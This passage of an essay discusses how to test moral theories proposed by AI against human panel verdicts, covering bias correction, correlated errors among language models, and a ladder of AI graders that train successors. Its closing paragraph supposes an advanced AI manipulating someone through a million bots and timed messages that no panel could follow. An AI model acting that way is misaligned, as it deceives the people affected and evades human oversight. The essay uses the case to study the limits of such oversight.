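Even a perfect theory will fail wherever the panel is mistaken, so one failure shouldn't be enough to reject it. But if its supporters can blame the panel for every failure, the test is worthless because no result could count against the theory.

Rawls allowed a principle to overrule some judgments. In his example, people blame others for character traits that those others could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When shown that this conflicts with a rule against condemning people for such traits, they often keep the rule and withdraw the blame. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to find out why the original judgment went wrong, perhaps because of a false belief or what he called "a narrow bias of some kind".

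A fair test should be stricter, since the theory's supporters will be looking for reasons to discount the panel's judgment. The researchers could adopt this rule before the test:

1. They publish the original score, and nothing that happens later changes it.
2. They reopen a verdict only if there is evidence of a mistake on a list they drew up beforehand. The list might include misreading the case, believing something false about the facts, and giving a different answer when only the wording changes.
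3. They correct the mistake and give the case to a new panel, which knows neither the theory nor the first panel's verdict. The new verdict goes into a second score.
4. They look just as hard for mistakes in the verdicts that the theory predicted correctly.
5. If the second score favours a rival by more than 20 to 1, counting situations instead of cases, the theory has failed. Its supporters may revise it, but the revised version needs new test cases.

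If the panel is right 80 per cent of the time, the rival needs a lead of three situations to pass that threshold, because a lead of two gives a ratio of only 16.

Suppose the theory permits Tom's lie and the panel condemns it. Follow-up questions show that half of those who condemned it thought the son would soon visit and expose the lie, although the story says nobody ever finds out. Because they misread the story, a new panel gets a version that makes clear the son can't visit. If this panel approves of the lie, the theory gains a point in the second score. If it also condemns the lie, because the dying man was entitled to the truth, the failure stands. The theory's supporters can't dismiss the new panel as squeamish, because squeamishness isn't on the list.

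The fourth part of the rule can matter more than it seems to. Suppose the theory beats a rival in eight of twelve situations, which gives a ratio of 4⁴, or 256. The researchers re-examine only its four failures and find that two rested on mistakes. The score becomes ten to two, and the ratio rises to 65,536. They then re-examine the eight original successes and find that three of those also rested on mistakes. The corrected score is seven to five, and the ratio falls to 16.

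### Testing a theory that most people reject

The rule most disadvantages a theory whose main value would be to correct what people now think. In a port that depended on the slave trade in 1750, a theory that condemned slavery might have failed the test badly. The researchers could have excluded the merchants, who stood to gain, and corrected false beliefs about enslaved people. But some townspeople might have known the facts, had no money at stake and still not cared.

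Supporters of such a theory could predict how verdicts will change as people learn more, as in the example of Tom's lie. Saying only that everyone will agree in the end isn't enough, because supporters of a bad theory can say the same. Suppose 75 per cent of a panel think it is permissible to keep pigs in small crates. The AI predicts that this will fall to 45 per cent after members spend a month visiting farms and reading about what pigs can feel. A rival theory's supporters predict 70 per cent. Researchers can test both predictions, and a control group that spends the month on something else will show how much opinion would have changed anyway.

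Another group should get equally vivid material on the other side, such as visits to families who would lose their farms. If each group moves towards the side it heard from, the experiment has mainly shown that vivid material is persuasive. The result is more interesting if the farm visits change many minds and the family visits change few, especially if people who get both kinds of material also end up opposing the crates.

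A corrective theory should also match the panel's judgments in cases where there is no special reason to distrust the panel. Rawls proposed using principles to find errors in people's judgments only after those principles had passed his other tests, which included matching most considered judgments and winning acceptance in open discussion. A theory that contradicts people about nearly everything would not have passed these tests.

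The researchers could ask the panel again after one year and after five. The delay would allow temporary persuasion to wear off, as most of the effect of talking to an AI did in the British policy experiments. But opinions also change for reasons unrelated to insight. If cheap substitutes for pork appear, people may condemn pig farming because doing so no longer requires any sacrifice. Waiting is also of little use to anyone who has to make a decision this year.

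The researchers could also use several panels from different countries and religions. If three panels are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their agreement favours the verdict they share by 4³, or 64 to 1. That ratio shrinks if the panels have all watched the same documentaries or asked the same AI for advice. The results would also be hard to interpret if two panels moved towards the theory and the third moved away.

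### Does it help if several AIs agree?

The researchers could ask separately built AIs to propose theories from the same verdicts. Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for this kind of convergence, reasoning that AIs getting at the truth should agree. But they might also agree because they make the same mistakes.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. The models come from three different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

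Newer models may behave differently, but greater accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even when they came from different companies. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

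All these questions had known answers, so the researchers could count shared mistakes, which nobody can do for disputed moral questions. Some evidence suggests that models don't simply converge on moral questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models gave different weight to concerns such as loyalty and harm, and that more capable models differed more from a human sample. The study was small, and the differences may come from how each company trains its models. If AIs that disagree about many moral questions all propose the same theory, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among near-copies. But three AIs that learned from much the same text should count for far less than three independent witnesses. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and they always make the same mistakes, their agreement gives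 a ratio of 4, the same as one AI alone.

### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they do philosophy, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. The best of these AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. The graders are supposed to reward skill in reasoning whether or not they agree with the conclusion.

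The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can see that Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write anything as good. If this holds at every level, each generation can pick successors better than itself.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that graders might reach a level where they can't recognise work better than their own. He also accepts that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the ladder could lead to either theory. He thinks it more likely that sufficiently skilled graders would see which theory is true, much as people who know enough biology see that evolution happened. But biologists could check their reasoning against fossils and living species, while the graders would have only arguments.

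Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one AI model's answers to mark other models. Less accurate models scored too high because mistakes they shared with the marking model counted as correct, and more accurate models scored too low because they lost marks on questions the marking model had got wrong. The ladder's graders would judge reasoning instead of comparing answers, which should help. However, Bentham's Bulldog lets them treat a sufficiently wrong conclusion as a sign of bad reasoning, so a grader who thinks it absurd that pigs matter as much as people could mark down the best argument for that view.

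Small preferences could also build up. If the first human graders slightly favour elegant arguments, they will select AIs that favour elegance, and those AIs may select successors that favour it even more. Researchers could check every generation by giving the AIs arguments with planted errors. This would show whether the AIs could still spot a bad inference, but not whether they accepted the right moral premises. Researchers would still have to test any theory that came out of the ladder on new cases, with a panel that had never seen the theory.

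### Extending the theory to unfamiliar situations

A moral theory may judge cases about hospitals, farms and promises correctly and still go wrong about things nobody has met before, such as a mind that can be copied. Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as working out how to extend our concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. A test of only familiar cases won't show whether the AI's theory does this well.

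Researchers can get some evidence by holding back whole subjects instead of individual cases. For example, they could give the AI no verdicts about animals, then test its theory only on cases about animals. By repeating this with other subjects, they could see how much worse its theories do as the cases become less like the ones it learned from. If its success rate falls from 90 per cent on familiar subjects to 60 per cent on new ones, nobody should rely on its theories for cases about copied minds. Even a steady 90 per cent would be only modest evidence, because people have settled ways of thinking about animals, which the AI has read about.

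Someone also has to decide which facts to include in the description of a new case. Kierans and colleagues observe that there is no general method for identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, so existing tests cover only the features their designers thought of. Someone writing a story about copying a mind might mention that the original agreed to it but leave out that the copy will wake up in debt. The panel's verdict then depends partly on what the writer noticed. Researchers could have several writers describe the same situation separately and check whether the panel reaches the same verdict on each description.

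Some situations may be too complicated for any panel to judge. Carlsmith's example is an advanced AI that has to decide whether a way of dealing with people is manipulative when it involves a million bots and a data structure no human could follow. If the researchers broke the plan into parts and asked the panel about each, they might miss the manipulation. A thousand messages could each be honest and harmless while their order and timing leave the recipient unable to reach any conclusion except the one the AI intended.
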